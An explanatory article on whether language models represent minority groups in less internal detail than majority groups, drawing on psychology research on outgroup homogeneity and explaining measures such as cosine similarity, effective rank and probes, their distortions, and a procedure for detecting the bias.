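# Do language models represent minority groups in less detail than majority groups?

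## What it means for a model to represent a group in detail

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, which it learns to do from a large amount of human writing. When such models write about people, they often portray members of some groups, including racial minorities, as more alike than members of other groups. Researchers call this tendency homogeneity bias. The term covers only what the models write. It is a separate question whether they also store less detail about minorities internally, and another whether a lack of stored detail causes the uniform writing.

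Short stories written by ChatGPT illustrate the bias. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had it write 500 stories of 30 words each about an African American man and another 500 about a White American man, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two of the stories about the African American man open with "In a world divided by prejudice". In one he shatters stereotypes with his compassion, in the other he defies them with intelligence and compassion, and in both he moves others to embrace unity. One story about the White American man has him running marathons in the blazing sun, and another has him giving up a comfortable life for a rural village.

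That comparison exaggerates the difference. The two near-identical stories are the most similar pair in their batch, and the stories about the White American man also have stock themes. In ten randomly drawn pairs, he repeatedly confronts his privilege and learns to value diversity. On average, texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans still resembled one another more than texts about White Americans did.

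### How a model turns words into numbers

Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Much of this research uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads "France" as one token but splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra" (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, 2022). The model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates every token's list using information from the tokens around it. The numbers computed at a given layer are called a hidden state.

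Older systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, while in newer ones the list depends on the sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, illustrates this with the word "dog" in two sentences, one about a dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. If a model takes context into account, its hidden state for "dog" differs between the two sentences.

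Researchers usually compare two such lists, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, with each list treated as an arrow in space, so the result depends only on the arrows' directions. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0.

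Even texts with little in common can have a high cosine similarity. Ethayarajh found that hidden states lie in a cone of directions so narrow that, in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. The ten random pairs of stories about a White American man also score between 0.81 and 0.91, although the stories in some pairs share little. A score is therefore informative only when compared with another score from the same model and layer.

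Whole texts can have embeddings too. Lee and colleagues fed ChatGPT's stories into BERT, a separate model that served as an encoder, turning each finished text into a list of numbers. Their scores measure how similar BERT's embeddings of the stories are. The scores don't use ChatGPT's own hidden states, so they don't show how much detail ChatGPT stores about anyone.

### Four things that studies call coarse representation

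Granularity is how finely a model distinguishes the members of a group from each other. The most direct way to examine it is to look at how far apart the model's representations of those members are. Suppose a researcher describes a hundred different Hispanic Americans to a model, one at a time, records the hidden state for each, and does the same for a hundred White Americans. If the hidden states for the Hispanic Americans lie closer together, the model represents them more coarsely.

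A model can distinguish two groups without representing either in detail. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the hidden states of nine models to distinguish texts in African American Vernacular English from texts in Standard American English with over 99% accuracy. The classifier could be this accurate even if a model gave nearly the same hidden state to all speakers of the same dialect.

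Researchers can also measure detail by how many facts about an individual they can read from a model's hidden states. They read each fact with a probe, a simple predictor trained to recover one piece of information. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in an open model with 13 billion parameters. To compare groups, researchers could test whether probes recover, for example, the profession or politics of a Hispanic American as accurately as those of a White American.

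A good probe score may also reveal little about the model. If a user mentions grandchildren, for example, a program that merely counts words could guess the user's age. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore compares each score with a floor, the accuracy that simple inputs already allow. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them on users' demographics, and found that some of the claims hold up against such a floor, while the text itself largely explains others. The signal can also be faint in real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes generally beat simple guessing only in some of the models' later layers.

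Measuring the spread of a group's representations can't replace testing which facts can be read from them, or vice versa. A model might keep a hundred people far apart only because their names are spelled differently, while storing almost nothing else about them. It might also place them close together and still encode each person's profession in a few small but reliable differences.

Two further findings often appear under the same heading, though neither measures granularity. One concerns a single name or word whose representation hardly changes with context. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, took 1,000 sentences containing the name "Taylor" and substituted thousands of other American first names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". In the four models they examined, the rarer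 a name was in the training text, the more alike its hidden states were from sentence to sentence. (They also argued that the models had overfitted rare names, meaning that they had tied them too closely to the few contexts seen in training. A result about changes between layers supported that reading, and Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew it after finding a bug in the code.)

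A rigid representation can still be distinctive. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, describe a word in BERT as a cloud of points, one for each sentence in which it occurs. Rarer words have smaller clouds. But a classifier trained to identify a word from one of its points erred on only 3% of examples for rare words, compared with 40% for words that occur more than ten million times. Similarly, a hundred rare names could each have a small, rigid cloud and still lie far from one another. Rigidity means that the model adapts a name poorly to its context, which doesn't imply that it confuses the people with such names.

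Models also confuse several minority groups with one another. In their later study of country names in BERT, Zhou and colleagues found that France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries and Haiti with 59, so BERT represents Haiti less distinctly than France. This is a loss of detail between groups, and a model that confuses Haiti with other countries may still distinguish one Haitian from another, or it may not.

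### Three meanings of "minority"

A group can be a minority because it has few members, because the training text rarely mentions it, or because it has low social status. These often coincide, so it is hard to tell which one affects how a model represents the group. Nonbinary people, for instance, are few, and the pronouns some of them use are rare in training text. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models describe nonbinary personas with less variety than most others, and any of the three could explain this.

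Women are a more useful test case because they are not a minority in number. Lee and colleagues call them the "gender minority group" because of their status. Women are also mentioned less often than men, at least by the crude measure of pronouns. According to *MISGENDERED* (2023), about 553 million documents in C4, a large collection of web text, contain "he" and 348 million contain "she"; in the Pile, another training collection, the figures are 162 million and 68 million. *ROBBIE* (2023) finds the same imbalance in most of the public datasets it covers. So if models store less detail about women than about men, the size of the group can't be the reason, but fewer mentions or status could be.

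Names show that the number of people and the number of mentions can come apart in the other direction too. Wolfe and Caliskan sorted first names by the gender and race of most of their bearers and counted how often each name occurred in four bodies of text. These are the counts for the median name in four of their eight groups:

| Group | OpenWebText | BookCorpus | Wikipedia | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
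| White men | 13,593 | 3,074 | 28,455 | 163,014 |
| Black men | 12,138 | 2,644 | 21,857 | 125,743 |
| White women | 2,142 | 1,191 | 5,968 | 41,710 |
| Black women | 1,034 | 578 | 1,566 | 16,843 |

White women far outnumber Black men in the United States, yet the median Black man's name is more frequent than the median White woman's in all four collections. If detail depends on how often a name appears in text, models should represent such Black men's names in more detail than such White women's names, but if it depends on racial status, we should expect the reverse. The counts only roughly measure how often people are mentioned, since a first name may also be a surname, a place or an ordinary word.

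A group's status can also matter more than its size in what a model writes, so the mix of people in a model's stories may not match the population. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared the castes in GPT-4's stories about Indian birth rituals with census figures for four states. In every state, the high-status General castes appeared more often than their share of the population, at least when the prompt did not ask for diversity. This result concerns how often castes appear in the stories, which is different from how varied the characters are.

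The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Lee and colleagues suggest that homogeneity bias may arise because the training text contains fewer examples of some groups, or because its writers describe those groups in stereotypes. More text about a group would help with a shortage of examples, but it would do little about stereotypes if it repeated them.

Counting mentions is further complicated because writers usually name the identity of a marked group and leave the default group's identity unstated. English text contains a great deal about White American men, but comparatively little of it uses the words "White American man". A prompt with that phrase may therefore draw on a narrow and unusual part of the training text, perhaps the part that discusses race and privilege. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that their experiment may understate the bias.

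### Three claims, and the gaps between them

The argument that coarse representation causes stereotyped output depends on three claims. The first is that models store less detail about how members of minority groups differ from one another than they do for majority groups. The second is that this lack of detail produces the stereotypes. The third is that changing what the model stores or computes works better as a remedy than changing the prompt, the sampling or the finished text.

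The storage claim needs evidence from inside models, but *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) observes that most studies of demographic bias examine only outputs. Outputs are a poor guide to storage because a model can write uniformly for reasons unrelated to how it stores groups. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 general-knowledge questions from a model trained on human preferences. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster. Yet that kind of training preserved about two thirds of the original uncertainty over each next token, so the model still assigned probability to alternatives that no longer appeared in its finished answers.

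Such uniformity may also affect every group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) found that four models' answers were less varied than people's on every question and by nearly every measure. This flattening is evidence about minorities in particular only if it is greater for them than for majorities.

Even if the storage claim is true, the causal claim could be false, because a model need not use everything that a probe can find in its hidden states, and missing detail may not affect its output. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) notes that the associations inside models often differ from the models' behaviour. A model might store rich detail about African American men and still begin every story with prejudice, because that opening is the most likely one. Ruling out another explanation doesn't establish the causal claim either. *Token Sampling Uncertainty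 Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) found the bias in sentences written by six models and concluded that differences in how uncertain the models were about each next token did not account for it. Internal representation remains a possible cause, but testing it requires changing the stored detail and checking whether the stories change.

Even if it were proven that coarse storage produces stereotypes by default, that would not settle the choice of remedy, because a prompt that supplies a profession, a home town and a temperament could be enough to prevent them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an influential argument about the general sameness of model output, which held that because a change in sampling had failed to make answers more diverse, the solution must lie in training. The paper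 calls this a "logical jump" and shows that changes to the prompt reliably increased diversity.

Internal changes also have drawbacks. When Zhou and colleagues gave BERT extra training on sentences about 20 countries, its performance at filling in those countries' names rose by 13% but fell by 3% for other countries. A successful internal fix also wouldn't prove that the model had stored too little detail about a group, because pushing its hidden states in a new direction might make its stories more varied whatever had made them uniform.

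## Why people see some groups as more alike than others

People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to (outgroups) as more alike than members of their own group (the ingroup). Psychologists call this the outgroup homogeneity effect. They disagree about its causes, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions about language models, which belong to no group.

### How varied a group seems

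The simplest way to measure how much variety people see in a group is to ask them. Quattrone and Jones (1980) had people rate a group's overall variety. The scale for this kind of rating can run from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different". Park and Rothbart (1982) asked 90 sorority members how similar the women in their own sorority and in two others were, and the members saw more variety in their own. According to Brauer (2001), later studies found the same effect among men and women, young and old people, and students of engineering and business.

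In other methods, people estimate how a trait varies within a group. *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996) describes one in which people distribute 100 imagined group members over six categories, from "very introvert" to "very extrovert". Linville, Fischer and Salovey (1989) found the effect among young and old people, and calculated several measures from such distributions. One, the probability of differentiation, is the chance that two randomly chosen members fall into different categories. It is zero if all 100 members are in the same category, and rises as they are spread more evenly.

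Researchers can also ask what percentage of a group fits its stereotype. Park and Judd (1990) compared the methods and found that how much people thought a group's members varied seemed unrelated to how strongly they believed its stereotype. For example, someone might think accountants are very introverted on average but differ a lot from one another. Studies of language models likewise differ in whether they measure variation or stereotyping. Lee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's stories, and they liken this method to human ratings of similarity. They liken earlier work, which examined how heavily a model's descriptions rely on a group's defining traits, to measures of stereotyping.

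A person who sees little variety in a group may be right. Park and Rothbart therefore argued that studies should include members of both groups being compared. If the members of each of two sororities think the other sorority is more uniform than their own, at least one sorority must be wrong.

Mullen and Hu (1989) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that the effect is reliable but small. It was larger for real, lasting groups than for groups that researchers created in a laboratory. The average may be a poor guide to the effect for racial groups, though, because nearly all research up to the mid-1990s used what Judd et al. (1995) call "safe" groups, such as business students or the elderly, which have little open hostility between them.

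### How the brain responds to faces of another race

Such ratings don't show whether people store less detail about an outgroup or merely describe it in more general terms. Brain imaging can help distinguish these possibilities, at least for faces. The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, becomes less active when the same face appears twice in a row and recovers when a new face appears. The size of the recovery indicates how differently the region represents the two faces.

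In *Human Face-Selective Cortex Does Not Distinguish between Members of a Racial Outgroup*, Reggev, Brodie and colleagues (2020) showed pairs of faces to 29 White participants in a brain scanner. When the pair showed two different White men, activity in the face-selective area recovered from the drop that a repeated face causes. When it showed two different Black men, the area responded as if the same man had appeared twice. A computer measure of image similarity gave nearly the same average for the Black men (0.717) as for the White men (0.715), so the photographs don't explain the difference. Participants were also slower to tell Black men apart.

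*Neural adaptation to faces reveals racial outgroup homogeneity effects in early perception* (Hughes, Camp and colleagues, 2019) found that the brain's response recovered more from adaptation when participants saw new faces of their own race than new faces of another race. The response was also more sensitive to physical differences between own-race faces. The difference between races appeared in early face-selective areas and matched differences in how well participants perceived and remembered the faces.

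These studies come closer than ratings do to showing that people represent an outgroup in less detail. They don't prove that the weaker brain response causes the poorer memory, because the researchers measured both without manipulating either. The finding may not extend to all faces. In Reggev and colleagues' behavioural tests, participants told Black women apart about as quickly as White women, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the photographs of Black women were less similar to each other than those of White women. Someone who confuses two people's faces may also still know a lot about them.

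### When minorities see themselves as more alike

The outgroup homogeneity effect can also reverse. Simon and Brown (1987) gave people a perceptual task, told them it revealed a style linked to personality, and varied how many others supposedly shared that style. People who believed they were in the majority saw the minority as more alike, as the effect predicts, but so did people who believed they were in the minority. Later studies found the same pattern with real minorities, and Mullen and Hu's meta-analysis found it as a general tendency.

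Status also seems to affect how alike group members appear. Lorenzi-Cioldi used a memory test in which people try to recall who said what in a discussion. Someone who mixes up two members of a group has probably not been treating them as individuals. High-status participants mixed up members of the outgroup more often than members of their own group, while low-status participants did not.

In *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) asked whether powerful groups might really be more varied than less powerful ones. They divided 80 people into ten sessions of eight strangers. In each session, they randomly assigned four people to be "workers", who would solve creative tasks, and four to be "judges", who could raise the workers' pay from $6 to as much as $10. Everyone introduced themselves and then rated all eight people from 1 to 9 on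 traits such as "stubborn" and "creative". In a second study, 78 observers watched videotapes of these sessions and gave similar ratings. Only some of the observers knew that the judges had power over the workers.

The table shows the average gap between a rater's highest and lowest ratings within each group. A larger gap means the rater saw more variety in the group.

| Who gave the ratings | Gap among judges | Gap among workers |
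|---|---|---|
| Judges | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Workers | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| Observers who knew about the power difference | 3.10 | 2.74 |
| Observers who did not know | 3.35 | 2.83 |

The workers saw less variety among themselves than among the judges. The observers also saw less variety among the workers, including those observers who didn't know that one group had power over the other. These observers had no stake in either group and couldn't have been relying on beliefs about powerful people, so the judges had probably behaved in more varied ways. In the recordings, judges also talked about themselves for longer (35 seconds on average, compared with 30 for workers) and mentioned more traits and interests, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

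Only the judges failed to notice the difference, so a person's own power may also affect what they see. But the evidence comes from only ten sessions, and when the researchers asked observers directly how similar each group's members were, the answers did not differ significantly between judges and workers. The earlier findings also conflict with a study by Brauer, which tested the common claim that the outgroup homogeneity effect is stronger among high-status groups and found no support for it.

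### Competing explanations

The most common explanation is that people know their own group better. They meet its members more often and in more kinds of situations, so they remember more of them. They judge how varied the group is from the members they remember, and a larger set is more likely to include unusual people.

A person with a perfect memory and no prejudice could still show the effect, because small samples usually make a group look less varied than it is. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and many people each estimate its variance from the group members they have met, using the standard correction for small samples. Their estimates will be right on average, but only because a few large overestimates make up for many underestimates. If each person has met two members, 68% will underestimate the variance, compared with 56% if each has met ten. Since most people meet fewer members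 of an outgroup, most will see it as less varied than their own group.

A simulation by Van Rooy, Van Overwalle and colleagues (2003) also suggests that ordinary learning could be enough to produce this pattern. They used a small neural network of interconnected units and a learning rule that adjusts the connections to reduce the network's errors. It reproduced several biases in how people judge groups, including group homogeneity. The network has no motive to favour a group or protect its self-esteem, so the pattern can arise without such motives, though they may still play a part in people.

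Familiarity can't fully explain the effect, because men and women know each other well and still show it. Familiarity could explain why members of a real minority see the majority as more varied, if they spend most of their time among majority members. But it can't explain Simon and Brown's result, because their participants had no more experience of one invented group than of the other.

Explanations based on status and power differ in whose status matters. Fiske and colleagues argue that the observer's does, because people who depend on others have reason to study them as individuals, while powerful people have less reason to pay attention to those below them. Lorenzi-Cioldi argues that the status of the observed group matters instead, because people at every level share a norm of treating high-status people as individuals. Guinote and colleagues add that power frees people to behave in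 more varied ways. If so, observers who see more variety in a powerful group are partly right.

Mullen (1991) argues that a small group stands out against the majority, so people pay attention to its most typical members and overlook how much the others differ.

**Motivation.** People may also want a group to look uniform. Devos and colleagues list several reasons that researchers have proposed, including making an outgroup seem predictable and justifying discrimination against it. Simon and Brown thought that belonging to a minority can threaten people's self-esteem, and that minority members respond by stressing what they have in common, especially their good qualities. Simon later offered a less emotional explanation, that people in a minority are more likely to think of themselves as group members than as individuals.

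If motives influence how alike people think their group's members are, attachment to the group should too. *Perceived variability as a function of group status and identification* (1995) describes an experiment in which 131 students received false feedback that their group was more or less intelligent than another. Among students told their group was less intelligent, those who identified weakly with it gave different ratings of how alike its members were than the others did, which a theory based only on exposure to examples wouldn't predict.

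### What the explanations predict for a language model

Explanations based on the observer's own motives or position can't apply directly to a language model, which has no self-esteem to defend and does not depend on judges for its pay. They could still apply indirectly, because people with such motives and positions wrote the text the model learned from.

If familiarity is the main cause, models should store more detail about groups that the training text mentions more often, and women's lower status should make no difference once women and men are mentioned equally often. If small samples are the reason familiarity matters, the effect should also fade quickly as examples accumulate. With 1,000 independent examples, estimates of a group's variance would still often be off by a few percent, but they would be too high almost as often as too low, and the median estimate would be less than 0.1%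 below the true value. Web text mentions women far more than 1,000 times, so a shortage of examples alone couldn't make a model represent women as uniform. It could do so for a very rare group, or for a larger one if most of its mentions repeat the same few descriptions.

If a group's status affects how alike its members seem, models should portray women as more alike than men, even though text mentions women often. In Lee and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's texts about women were more alike than those about men, but the difference was only about a ninth as large as the one between African and White Americans. This result is weak evidence for a general effect of status. It isn't strong evidence against one either, because the status gap between women and men may differ in size from the gap between African and White Americans, and the study measured only finished texts.

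Status could also affect models through real differences in behaviour. If powerful people do act in more varied ways, accurate text about them will be more varied too, and a model that learns from it will store more detail about them without introducing any bias. In that case, even if a model represented White men in more detail than Black men, researchers could not conclude that it understates the variety among Black men unless they also knew how varied the two groups really are.

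A third possibility is that a model copies the viewpoint of the people who wrote its training text. If outsiders wrote most of the text about a minority, the model would learn to describe that minority as an outgroup, even though the model has no ingroup. The level of detail would then depend on who wrote about the group, as well as on how often people wrote about it and on its status. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text about the same group, one on text by members and the other on text by outsiders. The familiarity explanation predicts no difference if both collections contain equally many distinct examples, but the viewpoint explanation predicts that the model trained on outsiders' text will represent the group in less detail.

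However, training a model on text by a group's own members might not remove the bias. The workers in Guinote and colleagues' experiment thought that they were more alike than the judges were, and a model trained on their descriptions could learn the same view.

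## How within-group detail is measured, and what distorts the measures

To test these predictions, researchers need to measure how finely a model distinguishes a group's members. They can do this in several ways, and a group can look uniform by one measure and varied by another.

### Measures of spread

Suppose a researcher has recorded a list of numbers, $x_i$, for each of $n$ members of a group. The most common measure is the mean pairwise cosine similarity, which averages the cosine similarity of every possible pair:

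$$C=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

A high value means that the lists point in similar directions. Lee and colleagues used this measure for ChatGPT's stories.

The mean distance from the group's centre depends on the lengths of the lists as well as their directions:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the lists. A high value means that the group is more spread out.

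Neither measure shows in how many ways the members differ. A hundred people could lie along a single line, perhaps from poor to rich, or they could differ in dozens of unrelated ways, and their average distance from the centre could be the same in both cases. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced in *The Effective Rank*, separates the two. To apply it to a group, researchers usually subtract the group's centre, find perpendicular directions that account for the spread, and calculate the share $p_k$ of the spread that lies along each one. Then

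$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

The result is 1 if everyone lies on one line and 10 if people are spread equally along ten perpendicular directions. Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as the equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance.

Answers can be very similar to each other and still vary in many directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compared metaphors that 15 models wrote about twelve topics. The metaphors about time were the least varied of the twelve topics by mean cosine similarity within each model's answers, but among the most varied by effective rank and a related count of directions. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the small differences that remained pointed in many directions.

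Self-similarity uses the same averaging for a different purpose. The lists are now the hidden states $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of a single word in $n$ different sentences, and Ethayarajh subtracts a baseline $B$, the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen words in the same layer:

$$S(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos(w_j,w_k)-B$$

A high value indicates the kind of rigidity that Wolfe and Caliskan found in rare names.

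### A worked example

Imagine two groups of four people, each represented by just two numbers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | (3, 4), (6, 8), (9, 12), (12, 16) | (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) |
| Centre | (7.5, 10) | (3, 3) |
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Distances from the centre | 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 | 1.0, 1.0, 3.6, 3.6 |
| Mean distance from the centre | 5.0 | 2.3 |

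The members of Group A are identical when measured by cosine similarity, but more than twice as varied as those of Group B when measured by distance. The measures conflict because all four members of Group A lie in the same direction and differ only in length, which cosine similarity does not measure. The lists in Group B all have length 5 and differ only in direction.

The better measure depends on what vector length represents in the model. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes one system in which angles represent how similar words are and length represents how general they are, so ignoring length would lose information. In other systems, length may reflect little more than how a name is spelled.

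Rescaling every list to length 1 removes the conflict, because the mean distance becomes 0 for Group A and 0.46 for Group B. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) notes that mean cosine similarity and total variance carry the same information once all lists have equal length.

The effective rank of Group A is 1. For Group B it is 1.7 under Roy and Vetterli's definition, which calculates the shares from the standard deviation along each direction. Many later studies use the variance instead, which gives 1.3. Wang warns that researchers often treat these two versions as the same measure.

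### Measures of facts and output

The usual score for a probe is its accuracy. If $a_i$ is a person's true profession and $\hat{a}_i$ is the probe's prediction, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i=a_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Comparing a probe's raw accuracy across groups can be misleading. If 80% of the people in one group are teachers and 50% in the other, a probe that always answers "teacher" scores 80% and 50% without using any information from the model. Each group therefore needs its own baseline of the kind Garg recommends, and the groups should be compared by how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that baseline.

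Two other measures apply to what a model writes. Token entropy describes how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives token $t$. If it gives "nurse" and "teacher" a probability of one half each, the entropy is 0.69. With ten equally likely professions, the entropy is 2.3. But "doctor" and "physician" at one half each also give 0.69, even though the two words describe the person in the same way.

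Probability of differentiation, which psychologists use for human judgements, works on categories:

$$P_d=1-\sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in category $c$. If eight of ten stories are about teachers and two are about nurses, the result is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. With five professions in two stories each, it is 0.8. The measure needs no encoder, which is why *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) used it on one-word and short-phrase answers. However, someone has to choose the categories, and the formula treats a nurse and a midwife as being just as different as a nurse and an astronaut.

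### What distorts the measures

Adding 20 to both numbers of every member of Group B leaves all the distances unchanged but raises the mean cosine similarity from 0.63 to 0.99. Real hidden states also have a large component in common, like the added 20. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced it to between one and five positions in the list, which they call rogue dimensions. In two late layers of the model XLNet, a single position out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

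Subtracting a baseline doesn't fully correct for this, because these positions can also determine which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one position from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The positions that dominated cosine similarity differed from those that most affected the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each position's average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarity matched human judgements of word similarity more closely.

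Effective rank has the same weakness. In a middle layer of a small, unmodified model, Wang found that one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance, which gave an effective rank of 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. Rescaling each token's vector to the same length raised the effective rank to 309.

A larger spread doesn't always indicate useful detail either. When Wang trained the same model repeatedly on just eight examples, its prediction error on other text was 75% higher than after normal training, but its effective rank was nearly twice as high.

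Generated texts are also similar partly because they answer the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt.

**Word frequency.** *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT with human judges on pairs of sentences that contain the same word. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged the word to have the same meaning in 54% of pairs, but a cutoff on cosine similarity classified only 25% that way. Cosine similarity was also too low for pairs of different frequent words. A group whose names are common in the training text may therefore look more varied than a group with rare names, even if people would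 see no difference.

A simple correction doesn't solve this. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a formula that predicted human ratings, the share of variation the formula explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* reports that a later method, which discounts a list's length according to the word's frequency, does resolve the underestimation.

A common name may be one token and a rare name three, so researchers have to combine the tokens' lists of numbers into one list. Many take the average. Numbers of opposite sign then partly cancel, but the average can be shorter than the original lists even when no signs are opposite. For example, (5, 0) and (0, 5) each have length 5, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), has length 3.5. In their study of country names, Zhou and colleagues found that names with more tokens tended to have shorter averaged lists, with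 a correlation of −0.92.

Using only the first piece avoids the shrinkage, but in models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2, the hidden state of the first piece can't contain anything about the pieces that follow. Choosing to use only the first piece can also reverse a result, as it did for country names.

**The encoder.** When researchers compare finished texts, the encoder may be the source of the bias. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with six alternatives, including another layer of BERT, a related model called RoBERTa and three encoders built for whole sentences. Texts about racial minorities and about women were more alike every time. But the encoders could all be wrong in the same direction. In the first version of *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Token Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025), Lee and Jeon point out that encoders learn from similar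 text and may have biases similar to those of the models under study.

With 500 texts for each prompt, Lee and colleagues had 124,750 pairs per prompt and almost 13 million in total. With that many pairs, nearly any difference is statistically significant. The gap in similarity between texts about women and texts about men was 0.037 standard deviations, yet its *t* statistic was 78.68, far above the value of about 2 that is usually enough for significance. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of texts about women would be more alike than a random pair about men only 51% of the time. For African and White Americans, where the gap was 0.33 standard deviations, the figure is 59%.

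The *t* statistic also exaggerates the certainty. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so one unusual text changes 499 scores, but the analysis treated those scores as independent observations. Researchers can avoid this error by repeatedly resampling whole texts and recalculating the gap each time.

**Feature dictionaries.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Counting the features that concern each group can give a misleading measure of detail, because a lower count for a minority could reflect the autoencoder's training alone. The autoencoder has a limited number of features and learns by reducing its average error over a body of text. If one concept occurs 10,000 times in that text and another ten times, a feature for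 the common one reduces the total error about a thousand times as much, other things being equal. The autoencoder may therefore have no feature for a rare concept that the model itself represents well.

### How the prompt signals a group

All these measures require telling the model which group a person belongs to. Researchers usually choose one cue, such as a first name, and assume that another would give the same result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They asked three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for advice on health, salary and legal questions where race should make no difference.

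The researchers signalled race by giving the user's name, stating the user's race, rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English, or putting an earlier conversation with a real user before the question. For each question, they calculated how far the cue shifted the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions.

How the prompt signalled race affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. The shifts in answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, while the shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with an average correlation of 0.49.

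The models could have treated the groups unequally despite a correlation of 0.98, because the correlation would be the same if every salary recommendation for Black users had been $1,000 lower. Both sets of shifts are also measured from the same no-cue answers, so chance variation in those answers raises every correlation. Since this affects both correlations, it can't easily explain why one is so much higher.

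The choice of cue also changed conclusions about bias. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced opposite results for which race received the higher salary or more "yes" answers. One reason is that models often don't recognise the user's race from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of Black users as Black if the prompt stated their race. The figure was between 5% and 36% when the cue was a name, and below 2% when it was earlier conversations.

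Tonneau and colleagues measured advice, so their results don't show how much variation a model represents within any group. But the same problem affects comparisons of spread. If a model only weakly associates a set of names with Black Americans, the spread of its hidden states for those names is weak evidence of how it represents Black Americans.

### A detection procedure

Researchers who want to know whether a model stores less detail about Hispanic Americans than about White Americans, for example, could proceed as follows.

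1. Choose names and descriptions that are equally frequent in the training text and have the same number of tokens in both groups, and place them in identical sentences. Matching on frequency removes the distortion, but it also removes any real loss of detail that rarity causes. The researchers should therefore run an unmatched comparison as well. A gap that survives matching needs another explanation, such as status or the content of the text.

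2. Signal the group with several cues, check that the model recognises the group from each one, and report the results separately. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues instead of a single pooled figure.

3. Record hidden states for equal numbers of people at several layers, standardise them, and calculate mean cosine similarity, distance from the centre and effective rank. Equal numbers matter because four people can differ along three directions at most, while a hundred can differ along many more. For generated texts, use several encoders and at least one measure that needs none. Researchers can also test an encoder directly by changing only the group's name in a fixed set of texts. If the texts become more alike when "White" becomes "Hispanic", the encoder is adding to the gap.

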